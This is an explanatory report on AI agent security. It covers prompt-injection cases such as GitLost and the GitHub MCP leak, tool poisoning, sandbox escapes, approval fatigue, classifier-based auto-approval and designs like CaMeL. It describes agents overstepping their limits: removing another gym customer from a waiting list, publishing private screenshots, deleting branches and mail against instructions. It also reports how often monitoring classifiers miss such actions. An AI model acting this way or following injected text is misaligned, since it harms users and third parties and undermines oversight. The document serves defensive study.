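Permission rules usually apply to one tool call at a time, but two permitted calls can together leak private data. Suppose a company's support agent is allowed to read private customer records to look up orders, and to post public comments to answer questions on a forum. If it reads an order and then includes the customer's address in a comment, the harness allows both calls because each follows the rules, and the address becomes public.

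The harness makes each decision from the tool's name and arguments. To stop an agent from leaking a private record in a public comment, it would also have to track where the comment's text came from. Banning public comments would prevent the leak, but then the agent couldn't do its job. The number of possible leaks also grows faster than the number of tools. An agent with ten tools that read private data and five that send data out has 15 tools to write rules for, but 50 pairs that could leak something.

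### A private file in a public comment

A published case from July 6, 2026 follows the same pattern. Levi's *GitLost* describes how the security company Noma leaked a private file through GitHub Agentic Workflows, a product in which an agent responds to events in a code repository. Anyone can open an issue (a bug report or request) in a public repository. When an issue was assigned, Noma's workflow started, and the agent read the issue and replied with a comment. The agent could also read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones. An outsider opened an issue requesting the contents of a private file, and the agent posted them publicly.

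The agent acted as a confused deputy, using its own permissions on the outsider's behalf. Noma used its own test repositories, so the demonstration did not expose another company's data.

GitHub had designed the product with hostile input in mind. GitHub's *Under the hood* (March 2026) assumes that an agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't. The agent therefore runs behind a firewall without access to login keys and can only propose changes. After it finishes, separate software checks the number and kinds of changes proposed, and removes secrets and unwanted content. These checks can miss a comment that leaks a private file, because a single comment is an ordinary change and the file may not contain anything that looks like a password.

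GitHub's default settings would have prevented this leak, so one could call it a configuration mistake. According to GitHub's *Cross-Repository Operations*, the agent's GitHub tools can by default read only the current repository and public ones, and an organisation must authorise access to other private repositories. But an organisation may have a good reason to let the agent read those repositories without wanting it to publish their contents.

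GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a way to hide content from an agent according to who wrote it and whether a maintainer approved it. A strict setting would hide strangers' issues, but an agent that sorts or answers those issues has to read them. GitHub Next acknowledged that this filtering "cannot prevent leaks across repos", because the system tracked private data but did not yet block its release. GitHub Next planned to add that control.

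Noma believed a code patch could not fix the flaw and proposed a warning in the documentation instead. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported in July that GitHub had not added the warning. Noma also advised organisations to give agents only the access they need and to limit what agents can post publicly, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection*.

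Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (May 2025) had already described a similar leak through GitHub's MCP server, which gives other companies' agents access to GitHub. A user asked an agent to look at the issues in a public repository. An instruction injected into one issue led the agent to publish the names of private repositories and the user's salary. Every tool worked as intended, so Invariant Labs concluded that GitHub could not fix the problem by changing its server.

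GitHub has since added partial protections. In August 2025, it began blocking tool calls that would put a detected secret, such as an access key, in a public repository (GitHub, 2025). This check would probably not catch a leaked salary. A December update let users enable only the tools they need and added a "lockdown mode" that restricts text from untrusted contributors (GitHub, 2025).

Invariant Labs, which sells agent security software, proposed a rule that limits an agent to one repository per session. To enforce it, the software only has to record which repository the agent used first. The rule would have stopped both GitHub leaks, but it also prevents legitimate work across two repositories, such as updating a program and its separately stored documentation. Designs that track where each piece of data came from aim to be less restrictive.

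### Leaks without an attacker

An agent can also combine permitted actions badly while trying to help. In September 2026, Glow's *PixelLeak* reported that coding agents had published on GitHub more than 13,000 internal images from over 300 organisations. Developers had asked their agents to include screenshots with code changes so that reviewers could see the result. The GitHub command-line tool the agents used could not attach images to a private review, so some agents created a public repository and put the images there.

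At one manufacturer, the images included a utility company's billing records. At a software vendor, more than a dozen agents adopted the method as a skill within a week and uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings, some showing unreleased features. Glow has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells security software for the computers these agents run on, but these were real leaks, not a lab demonstration.

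Glow began notifying the affected organisations on September 9. It advises them to remove the images and replace any credentials visible in them. The images are hard to find because 93% of the cases were in repositories under an employee's own username, which an audit of the company's account would miss. Scanners for leaked secrets also tend to read text rather than images.

The agent may also send a tool more information than it needs. *ToolMinimize* (2026) calls this over-sharing and considers it the most pervasive of the five privacy threats it identifies. A tool's operator can keep and analyse whatever it receives, even if the tool works correctly. In the invoice example, an agent that needs to check a supplier's tax number might send the whole invoice to the checking service. A rule that allows calls to the service would normally allow this one too.

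In *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), explicit privacy policies reduced unauthorised disclosure, but the effect varied across models. The researchers tested five model configurations in 120 sessions with synthetic personal data. The agent could see the data, but the policy prohibited passing certain details to a particular tool. The researchers varied how explicit the policy was and how strongly an apparent authority pressed for the data.

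*Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) examines cases in which several harmless tool results together reveal something private that the task did not require. For example, a pharmacy receipt, a calendar entry and a taxi booking might together suggest an illness. Marking each record as safe or private would not prevent this, because the sensitive information appears only when the agent combines the records.

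### Tools and logins with too much reach

A tool can do more than its name suggests. Gitshot, a small open-source tool for adding screenshots to code reviews, also publishes the screenshots where anyone can download them. An administrator who approved it by name might not realise that it could make company data public. About a third of the organisations that Glow identified had developers using gitshot.

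Read-only tools can have a similar problem. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's office software, searches a user's email and files to answer questions. The search changes nothing, but displaying the answer can leak the data. In June 2026, Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) disclosed a chain of flaws that could have let an attacker steal emails, meeting details, private files and login codes after one click on a link. The Next Web reports that the link led to a genuine Microsoft address, so ordinary phishing filters were unlikely to flag it. The chain combined a form of prompt injection with two conventional web flaws. According to TechRadar, none of the three could do much harm alone, and Microsoft fixed the problem that month.

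SearchLeak resembles EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in the same product. Both could have exposed private data, but EchoLeak didn't require a click. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* gives EchoLeak's severity as 9.3 out of 10 and reports Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited it in real attacks. Microsoft fixed it without users having to do anything, but a year later researchers found another way to get data out of Copilot.

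Logins can also give agents more access than their tasks require. The developers in Glow's cases wanted to show a few images to colleagues, but their agents' GitHub access allowed them to create public repositories in the developers' personal accounts. Noma's agent could read many repositories, although its job was to answer an issue in one. An invoice agent with a login for the whole mailbox also has more access than it needs.

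Logins with narrower access would reduce the possible loss in all these cases, but services don't always offer them, and an agent often doesn't know at the start which records it will need. Users may therefore grant broad access once to avoid repeated requests.

### Third-party tool servers

Connecting an MCP server lets the server's operator put text in the model's input. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026), a study from November, identifies three places where that text enters without validation. The model reads the tool's description when it plans, the argument descriptions when it fills in the arguments, and the result after the call. MCP sets no limit on the length or content of a tool's description.

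A malicious server can mislead the model through the information it supplies about its tools, such as their descriptions. Researchers call this tool poisoning. For example, if a user connects a currency converter to deal with foreign invoices, the tool's description could persuade the model to send it much more of an invoice than the amount. If the user has allowed the converter, the harness would treat the call as permitted.

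*Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) tested seven major MCP clients against four kinds of tool poisoning. The researchers found that malicious tool descriptions could lead to stolen credentials, surveillance and phishing. They acknowledge that their security scores are subjective, so the successful attacks are better evidence.

A server that is harmless when the user approves it can become malicious later by changing its tool descriptions. One server's descriptions can also include instructions meant to change how the model uses another server's tools. Approving a single tool may therefore not account for everything its server can influence.

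Tool servers also have ordinary software bugs. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) notes that they can mishandle credentials or let an attacker run commands. This matters especially for servers on the user's own computer, which in Claude Code run with the user's full access. Permission rules can limit which tools the model calls, but not what the server's own code does.

GitHub's *Security Best Practices* warns that unrestricted third-party tools can leak data or gain further rights. To reduce these risks, GitHub's workflows offer only GitHub's own tools by default, in read-only mode. GitHub also keeps the tool servers' credentials in a separate container, where a hijacked agent cannot read them directly. This limits credential theft, but the model still reads what the servers return.

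Users can remove some of the exposure. Claude Code's deny rules can hide a tool's description from the model, but a rule that only requires approval leaves the description visible. Disconnecting servers that the current task doesn't need is safest.

### Bugs in the enforcement code

Even a well-chosen rule fails if the software checks one thing and runs another. *Coding-Agenten* (Cornelißen, 2026) identifies this pattern in five security advisories published between October 13 and 16, 2026. The table lists four. The fifth concerns a flaw in the Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, that an update fixes.

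| Product | What went wrong | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Vibe | A hidden command could get through the approval check | Version 2.25.4 |
| Roo Code | The software could automatically approve a forbidden command | None, because the project has ended |
| JetBrains Junie CLI | The software started tool servers specified by an unfamiliar project | Version 26.8.3 |
| Z.ai ZCode | The software connected to a project's tool servers without asking | An update |

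The first two failures resemble OpenClaw's command-policy flaws, in which the software incorrectly predicted what the shell would do. The other two bypass the user's decision about whether to trust a downloaded project. Mistral released its fix on September 12, a month before the advisories, so users who updated promptly already had it. Roo Code's users have to switch to another product.

Similar mistakes can affect many products at once. *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants* (Mascellino, July 2026) reports that the security company Wiz found a way around approval in six coding assistants, involving symbolic links, which are file-system entries that point to other files. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, September 2026) describes a flaw that affected Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. Users could pin a plugin to one exact version to prevent unexpected changes,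 but the owner of the plugin's repository could still replace it with malicious code without the user clicking anything.

Sometimes the protection itself contains the bug. In June, GitLab's *CVE-2026-48529* (2026) described a flaw in the lockdown mode of GitHub's MCP server. When several people shared a server, the server checked everyone's requests with the first person's login. According to Docker, it could then classify an outsider's text as safe and pass it to the model without removing suspicious content. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-52644 · Github · Github Mcp Server* lists version 1.1.2 as the fix. Single-user installations would not have mixed up access this way.

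Sandboxes have weak points where they connect to the rest of the computer. *Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes* (Fadilpašić, July 2026) describes attacks in which a program outside the sandbox reads something the agent has produced inside it. Other programs need to use the files a coding agent produces, so its sandbox can't block all output. Isolation between agents can also fail. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 of OpenAI's evaluation agents, which were meant to be isolated from one another, had discovered a way to communicate.

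Developers can fix most of these bugs, like most of OpenClaw's, with an update. Leaks through permitted calls are harder to fix because the software is doing what its rules allow.

### How much damage each design allows

Permission limits help mainly because an attacker who misleads the model still has to work within them. The table compares OpenClaw under its default settings with a coding agent that has a working sandbox and logins with limited access.

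| Failure | Permission-bounded agent | OpenClaw with default settings |
|---|---|---|
| The model follows an injected instruction | The attacker can use the permitted tools, files and services | The attacker can use almost everything the user's account can reach |
| The agent publishes private data it was allowed to read | The loss covers the records that the agent's access includes | The loss is the same if the access is the same |
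| A malicious server misleads the model | The attacker can misuse the tools that the rules allow | The attacker may also get the model to run shell commands without approval |
| A bug lets a command escape every check | The command may have the user's full access | The command already has that access by default |

In the first row, the difference can be very large. Noma's agent could publish private files, but GitHub's design would still have kept it from reading its own login keys or sending data to arbitrary websites. An attacker who controlled OpenClaw's shell under the default settings would face neither limit. An always-on agent can also keep running overnight before anyone notices, while a coding session often ends when its user stops working.

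That time advantage disappears when the permission-bounded agent also starts by itself. GitHub's workflows respond to events without waiting for a person, and in Noma's setup a stranger could supply the text the agent read. The workflow had narrow tools, but it was almost as exposed to strangers as an always-on assistant.

The two designs also offer similar protection when both hold the same remote login, since a local sandbox does not limit what the remote service returns. A company's workflow may put more data at risk than a personal assistant, because it can have access to hundreds of employees' files. Deleting a public comment or image does not remove copies that other people have already made.

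## Do approval prompts stop harmful actions?

An approval prompt could stop a harmful tool call that no rule forbids, because the person answering it may know things the rules don't cover, such as which supplier is in a dispute or which files a colleague still needs. An agent can make such a call even without an attacker, by doing more than its user wanted while trying to help.

### Overreach without an attacker

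On August 10, 2026, ABC News in Australia reported on a man who had asked OpenClaw to book his gym classes. According to Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*, which calls him Andrew, the agent got around the booking limits and reserved classes months ahead. Andrew then asked whether it could move him up a waiting list. The agent removed another customer from the list, which moved Andrew from fourth place to third. When he asked it to put the other person back, it replied that it couldn't. The booking software reportedly had no check to stop users from cancelling each other's places.

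Andrew works for a company that sells AI products, and Information Age reports considerable public scepticism about his story. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), a government agency responsible for cyber security, nevertheless issued advice the next day. ASD (2026) noted that Andrew had not explicitly approved the removal and that the agent could not reverse it. It recommended giving agents only low-risk tasks and having a person review and approve their actions. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) calls the case Australia's first known autonomous AI hack.

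In an earlier, less damaging case, Jack Luo, a 21-year-old computer science student in California, told his OpenClaw agent to join Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, "and other platforms". The agent created a profile for him on a dating site and began screening possible matches. Luo told the news agency AFP he was looking for love, but that the profile didn't show who he really was, according to The Star's *Hot bots* (2026).

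Coding agents also overreach, and Anthropic keeps an internal log of such incidents. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared code repository. Another agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub login token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to change the structure of a live database. Anthropic attributes all three to the model taking initiative the user hadn't intended.

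*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) treats overreach as an authorization problem. Users rarely list everything an agent must not do, so the agent has to infer the limits, and it can complete the task while causing damage. *SNARE* (2026) found overreach in 19.51% of harmless tasks across a range of coding agents and models. The researchers designed the tasks to bring out this behaviour, so the everyday rate is probably lower.

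A prompt would have helped in some of these cases more than others. Luo would probably have refused a request to create a dating profile. Andrew might have seen only a technical request containing a booking number, with no sign that the booking was a stranger's. By August, OpenClaw ran shell commands without asking by default, so he may not have seen any prompt.

Telling an agent to ask first is not a reliable substitute for an approval prompt from the harness, which blocks the action until someone answers. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, cites a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and continued after she told it to stop.

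### How often people catch a dangerous command

In August 2026, Anthropic published a study of how well people use approval prompts to stop harmful actions. The 1,053 participants were paid professional testers who worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the experiment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command never ran, whatever the tester decided.

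The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode judged the same commands and blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to work out the full comparison.

| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused the command | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

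Requiring approval from both the human reviewer and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. A human reviewer adds little protection if they almost always agree.

People also did worse as the session went on, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same. This decline in attention is known as approval fatigue. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites earlier research on browser warnings and security dialogs, which found that people pay less attention to a message after seeing it many times.

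*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) reports similar evidence from real work. It followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents, through 11,429 reviews. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. The agents' changes had not become smaller, and approval of code written by people fell in the same repositories over the same period. Some of the increase may reflect trust that the agents had earned. But attention also seems to have declined, even though reviewing code is slower and more deliberate than answering a permission prompt.

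Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of permission prompts in ordinary use of Claude Code. This rate alone doesn't show that they approve carelessly, because most prompts concern harmless commands. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. By comparison, Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. Many of those rejections probably have nothing to do with safety, since a programmer may just prefer another approach. Still, they suggest that the same people read and push back when asked about something they understand and care about.

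### A study in which people did better

Yan's experiment was more favourable to human review. In it, 113 people without a professional software background supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, such as sending messages and making purchases. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or refused every action, and another relied on a model to review them. The third group set its own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

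The group with its own rules blocked the smallest share of unwanted actions, 20.1 percentage points less than the group prompted about every action and 14.5 points less than the group with automated review. Based on Yan's counts, the shares were very roughly 40%, 60% and 54%, respectively. People who answered every prompt therefore did at least about as well as the automated reviewer.

The two studies gave people different tasks, which may explain why this result seems to contradict Anthropic's. Yan's participants answered at most 18 prompts, which described everyday actions in plain words. They had also just judged several example actions, which may have made them more alert. Anthropic's testers had to notice one bad shell command in the middle of other work. Human review may therefore work tolerably well for a short list of understandable questions and badly for a long stream of technical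 ones. Even in Yan's study, people let through around 40% of the actions they should have stopped.

The result for self-written rules arose because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off most decisions until the agent was already working. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 at a prompt, and 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. The rules cut the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but they did not reliably save time once Yan included the time spent writing them.

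### How users loosen the rules

Users who tire of prompts can also reduce how many they get. Anthropic reported that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. It found that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed a programming language's interpreter, such as Python. An interpreter runs whatever program it is given, so Anthropic considers the two kinds of rule nearly equivalent. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

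A user who writes a rule that always allows Python probably wants to avoid prompts about test scripts, but the rule also covers a script that deletes the test data. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes how "always allow" choices reduce fatigue but silently widen what the user trusts. Codex also offers a narrower option that approves a type of action for the current session only, according to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*.

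Many users go further and turn off prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% had either used the mode that skips nearly all checks or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions began in that mode. Trębacz and colleagues found the same pattern among OpenAI's staff, a sizable minority of whom had allowed every command that begins with "python". Because these users work at an AI company, a lack of technical knowledge is unlikely to be the main cause.

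*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that how users reviewed actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had set the agent to run actions without asking. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the action, usually because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine whatever the script contains. A few reports fall into both groups. Because the researchers collected only cases that went wrong, these counts don't measure how often agents damage files, but they suggest that letting agents act without asking causes more trouble than confusing prompts.

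The two causes are connected, because a user who can't tell what a command will do gains little from reading the prompt and so has less reason to leave it on.

### Having a second model approve actions

Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's Auto-review replace most approval prompts with review by a second model. In outline, the agent proposes an action, the second model assesses how much harm the action could do and whether the user authorised it, and the harness then runs or refuses it. After a refusal, the agent can look for a safer way to continue or ask the user.

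Auto mode also tightens some controls. While it is on, Claude Code ignores allow rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code, so a user's old rule allowing Python no longer skips the check. Anthropic also designed the classifier never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service. A user who wants such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. In November, sessions started by another program still began in manual mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

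In OpenAI's April snapshot of 10,000 actions, Auto-review cut the number of questions people received from 720 to 3. At Gusto, a payroll company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions included at least one refusal.

A reviewer's errors matter as well as the number of prompts it avoids, because a reviewer that approved everything would avoid the most prompts. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that its classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 tool calls by its employees. It missed about nine (17%) of 52 real overreaching actions, collected from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. On 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, the classifier missed 5.7%.

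These rates reflect a deliberate choice to accept more misses in exchange for fewer false alarms. Anthropic's quick check alone missed only 6.6% of overreaching actions, but it blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. The slower second stage cut false alarms to 0.4% but let more overreaching actions through. Blocking one harmless action in twelve would annoy users, and annoyed users tend to turn the checks off. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented.

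Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's Auto-review caught 90.3% of artificial overreach cases and approved 99.1% of a sample of real actions that users had approved. The second figure is a good measure of convenience, but its value as a measure of accuracy is doubtful because it treats the user's decision as correct, and users also approve some dangerous commands. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that Auto-review does not guarantee security.

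Anthropic describes three serious actions that the classifier stopped during the company's own use of auto mode. One agent couldn't upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Another tried to shut down processes across roughly two thousand units of a computing cluster, and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. A third was supposed to set up read-only access to billing but chose a role with full administrative control. A tired user might well have seen the first action as just another upload.

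Anthropic also hired Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to test the classifier with artificial attacks. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. These rates don't predict the error rate in ordinary work, because the attacks were more malicious than anything Anthropic expects from its model there. A separate comparison by Trajectory Labs covers injected instructions, whose success depends heavily on the model being attacked.

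### When the request leaves the limits unsaid

The reviewers do much worse when nobody has told them where the limits are. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on 128 tasks such as cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting old files. The tasks involved no attacker, but the requests were deliberately vague. One told the agent to delete old experiment files without saying to delete only the user's own.

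The three reviewers approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that went beyond the intended limits. They also blocked between 10% and 37% of the legitimate ones. The rates at which they blocked the two kinds of action did not differ significantly. The table shows the results for Claude Code and Codex alongside the vendors' own figures.

| Test, all in 2026 | Harmful or unauthorised actions approved | Harmless or authorised actions blocked |
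|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, real employee actions (Anthropic, March) | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Codex, artificial overreach (OpenAI, April) | 9.7% | Not measured on this set |
| Claude Code, one dangerous command per tester (Anthropic, August) | 11% of 1,053 | Not measured on this set |
| Claude Code, vague requests (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, November) | 54% of 24 | 37% of 52 |
| Codex, vague requests (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, November) | 93% of 84 | 10% of 116 |

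The difference comes mainly from the kind of action. Anthropic's testers saw commands that were dangerous in almost any setting. In the November study, the same deletion could be right or wrong depending on whose files the user had in mind. For 132 of the 143 unauthorised actions, the rule they broke did not appear in the request or in anything the agent had found, so no reviewer could have judged them reliably from the information available. Switching to a stronger reviewing model did not consistently help, which fits this explanation.

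Yang, Zhou and colleagues then added one sentence to each request stating the limits, such as whose files the agent could delete and in which environment. On the same recorded actions, the reviewers wrongly approved between 8% and 26% of those 132, down from between 67% and 92%, and they also blocked fewer legitimate actions. When the agents repeated all the tasks with the longer requests, none proposed an unauthorised action in 384 runs. Claude Code left the system in the correct final state in 94% of tasks, up from 25%, and Codex in 99%, up from 34%.

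Real users would see a smaller benefit because the researchers took the extra sentences from the answer key, so they were always complete and correct. A user may forget an exception or not know about it. The advice is still easy to follow. In the invoice example, the agent has to guess which files "delete the duplicates" covers. The instruction "delete only duplicates that I saved in this folder this month" gives the agent and its reviewer specific conditions to check.

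When a request is vague, a person also has an advantage over a reviewing model, because the user knows whose files they meant even if they never wrote it down. Anthropic's study did not test this kind of knowledge, because its testers worked on assigned tasks and only had to recognise a command that anyone should refuse. An attentive user might do much better than the reviewers on the November tasks, provided the approval prompt states whose files the agent is about to delete.

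### How strong is the case for automated approval?

Anthropic and OpenAI chose the tests behind their figures, and the figures support features they sell. Anthropic published its August study to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The methods therefore deserve close scrutiny, though Anthropic also published the 17% figure, which is unfavorable to its product.

The 1,053 testers were working in someone else's code and had nothing of their own to lose. A programmer who might lose a week of work would probably read more carefully. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. Even if people working in their own code caught dangerous commands three times as often as the testers did, they would catch about 41%, less than half the classifier's rate.

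The fall from 17% to 5% is less certain. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people at different points in a session. Testers who reached 50 prompts may have been faster or less careful than average from the start. Fatigue is still the most likely explanation, since researchers have often found it elsewhere.

Anthropic's evidence from real sessions is weaker. Its staff examined sessions from May and June that a safety system had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, and Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems. If users follow that advice, they will do the riskiest work in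 manual mode, which will then look more dangerous even if it prevents more harm.

Anthropic's productivity figure has the same problem. At business customers that had adopted auto mode, people who used it submitted about 25% more code changes for review than people who didn't. Those who already delegated a lot of work to Claude Code had the most reason to turn auto mode on, so some of that difference probably existed beforehand.

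On present evidence, automated approval is very likely safer than prompts that the user barely reads, and certainly safer than no checks. It is much less clear whether it is safer than careful review by a person. In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully. The study of testers suggests that few people stay that careful for long, and many who believe they do are probably mistaken.

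### Asking less often

More prompts can make an agent less safe if the reviewer's attention runs out. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who becomes more likely with each question to approve without reading. In this model, the safest policy asks about fewer actions than it could, which saves the reviewer's attention for those that matter. The result comes from a simulation, not a study of people, and the best number of questions depends on how quickly the reviewer tires. Anthropic's testers already performed poorly early in the session, which gives some idea of how quickly reviewers tire.

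The wording of a prompt also matters. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* reports that most coding agents show the raw command on a single line, and that richer forms, such as a view of the exact changes to a file, are common only for edits. A prompt that said "this will cancel another customer's booking" would have given Andrew a fair chance to refuse. But the software would need to determine what the request does, and a badly designed website may not make that clear. A model could write the description, but it might get it wrong, and the user would then approve an action that was never shown on the screen.

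Approving a whole plan takes fewer decisions than approving each step, and users evidently engage with plans. But a plan covers only what the agent expects to do. Andrew might have approved a plan to "check the waiting list and improve your position", and the agent could have removed the other customer while still following it. Even with an approved plan, actions that affect other people or can't be undone need a separate check.

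In the invoice example, the agent could sensibly read the email and save the attachment without asking, since a backup can reverse any mistake in the folder. It would ask only before sending the reply, with a prompt that shows the recipient, the full text and any attached files. Most people will read one prompt per invoice, at least for the first few invoices. A business that receives eighty invoices a day would face the same conditions as in Anthropic's study. It would do better to let a classifier handle routine acknowledgements and have a person review only the replies that mention bank details or attach a file.

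## Can a design hold even when the model is deceived?

Training makes a model harder to deceive, but attackers can adapt to it. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of twelve published defences that rely on training the model or filtering what it reads. The attack success rates originally reported for most of these defences were near zero. In the test, attacks tailored to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

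Some designers assume that the model will sometimes obey hostile text, and they limit what the agent can do when that happens. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) states the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must have no way to trigger a harmful action.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this principle into a rule of thumb. Until models can reliably recognise and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in any one session:

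- It can process untrustworthy input.
- It can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

The rule builds on the lethal trifecta, but its last property also covers changes such as deleting a file. An agent that needs all three properties should be supervised, usually by a person who approves its actions.

Meta applies the rule to an email assistant. The developer can let the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, deny it access to private data, or restrict its sending, either to trusted recipients or to drafts a person has checked. For the invoice task, restricting sending is the most practical choice, because invoices may come from new suppliers and the agent needs the accounts folder. Strictly speaking, saving a file to that folder is also a change, but Meta's example restricts only sending.

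The rule is easy to remember, but it depends on judgements about trust. A trusted colleague may forward a stranger's email, and Meta acknowledges that a user may confirm a warning without reading it. The rule also doesn't address an agent's own mistakes.

### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six ways to build an agent that resists prompt injection. Each makes the agent less flexible, and most still leave the attacker some influence.

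| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing, if it arrives in a result |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any outside data | Change the contents of a planned call, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools examines each document and gives a tightly limited answer, such as yes or no | Change the answer about its own document |
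| Dual LLM | One model plans and calls tools, while another model without tools reads untrusted text | Distort what the second model returns |
| Code then execute | The model writes a whole program, which then runs on the untrusted data | Change the values that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The harness removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Affect the steps before the removal |

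The paper illustrates map-reduce with an agent that finds this month's invoices and emails them to accounting. A separate model looks at each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. At worst, an attacker can get a malicious file included in the email, which they could also have done by sending a real invoice.

A fixed plan gives much less protection when the tools in it are powerful. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a file assistant that commits in advance to only a search command and a move command. Hostile text could still influence which files it finds and where it moves them, so private files could end up on a public drive.

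"Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections" argues that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees with the current kind of language model. It recommends building agents for narrower jobs, but people are drawn to OpenClaw because it can do many kinds of work.

### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, combines the dual LLM and code-then-execute patterns. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), building on a two-model arrangement that Simon Willison had proposed in 2023. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

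1. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. It has not seen any email, web page or file.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs a fact from untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to a quarantined model. This model has no tools, and it returns a value in a set format, such as an email address. The privileged model never sees the value.
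4. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with who may read it. A value calculated from others inherits their labels.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that examines the tool, its arguments and their labels. The policy either allows the call or refuses it and gives a reason.

Keeping the privileged model away from untrusted text protects the choice and order of the tool calls, but not their contents. A deceived quarantined model can still return the wrong address to an otherwise correct program. The labels and policies are meant to catch this kind of error.

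They also address a weakness of ordinary permission rules, which check each call separately. The support agent described earlier could read private customer records and post public comments. Under CaMeL, a customer's address would keep its label after the agent copied it into a comment, and a suitable policy would block the comment.

### The invoice with a hostile attachment

Suppose the user writes, "File the new invoice from our paper supplier, pay it and confirm that we received it." The privileged model writes a program that finds the email, saves the attachment, has the quarantined model extract the amount and account number, pays the invoice, and sends a confirmation to the supplier's address listed in the user's contacts.

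The attachment contains a hostile instruction, and the quarantined model follows it completely. The table shows the outcome for four things the attacker might want, assuming the user's organisation has written policies for payments and outgoing mail.

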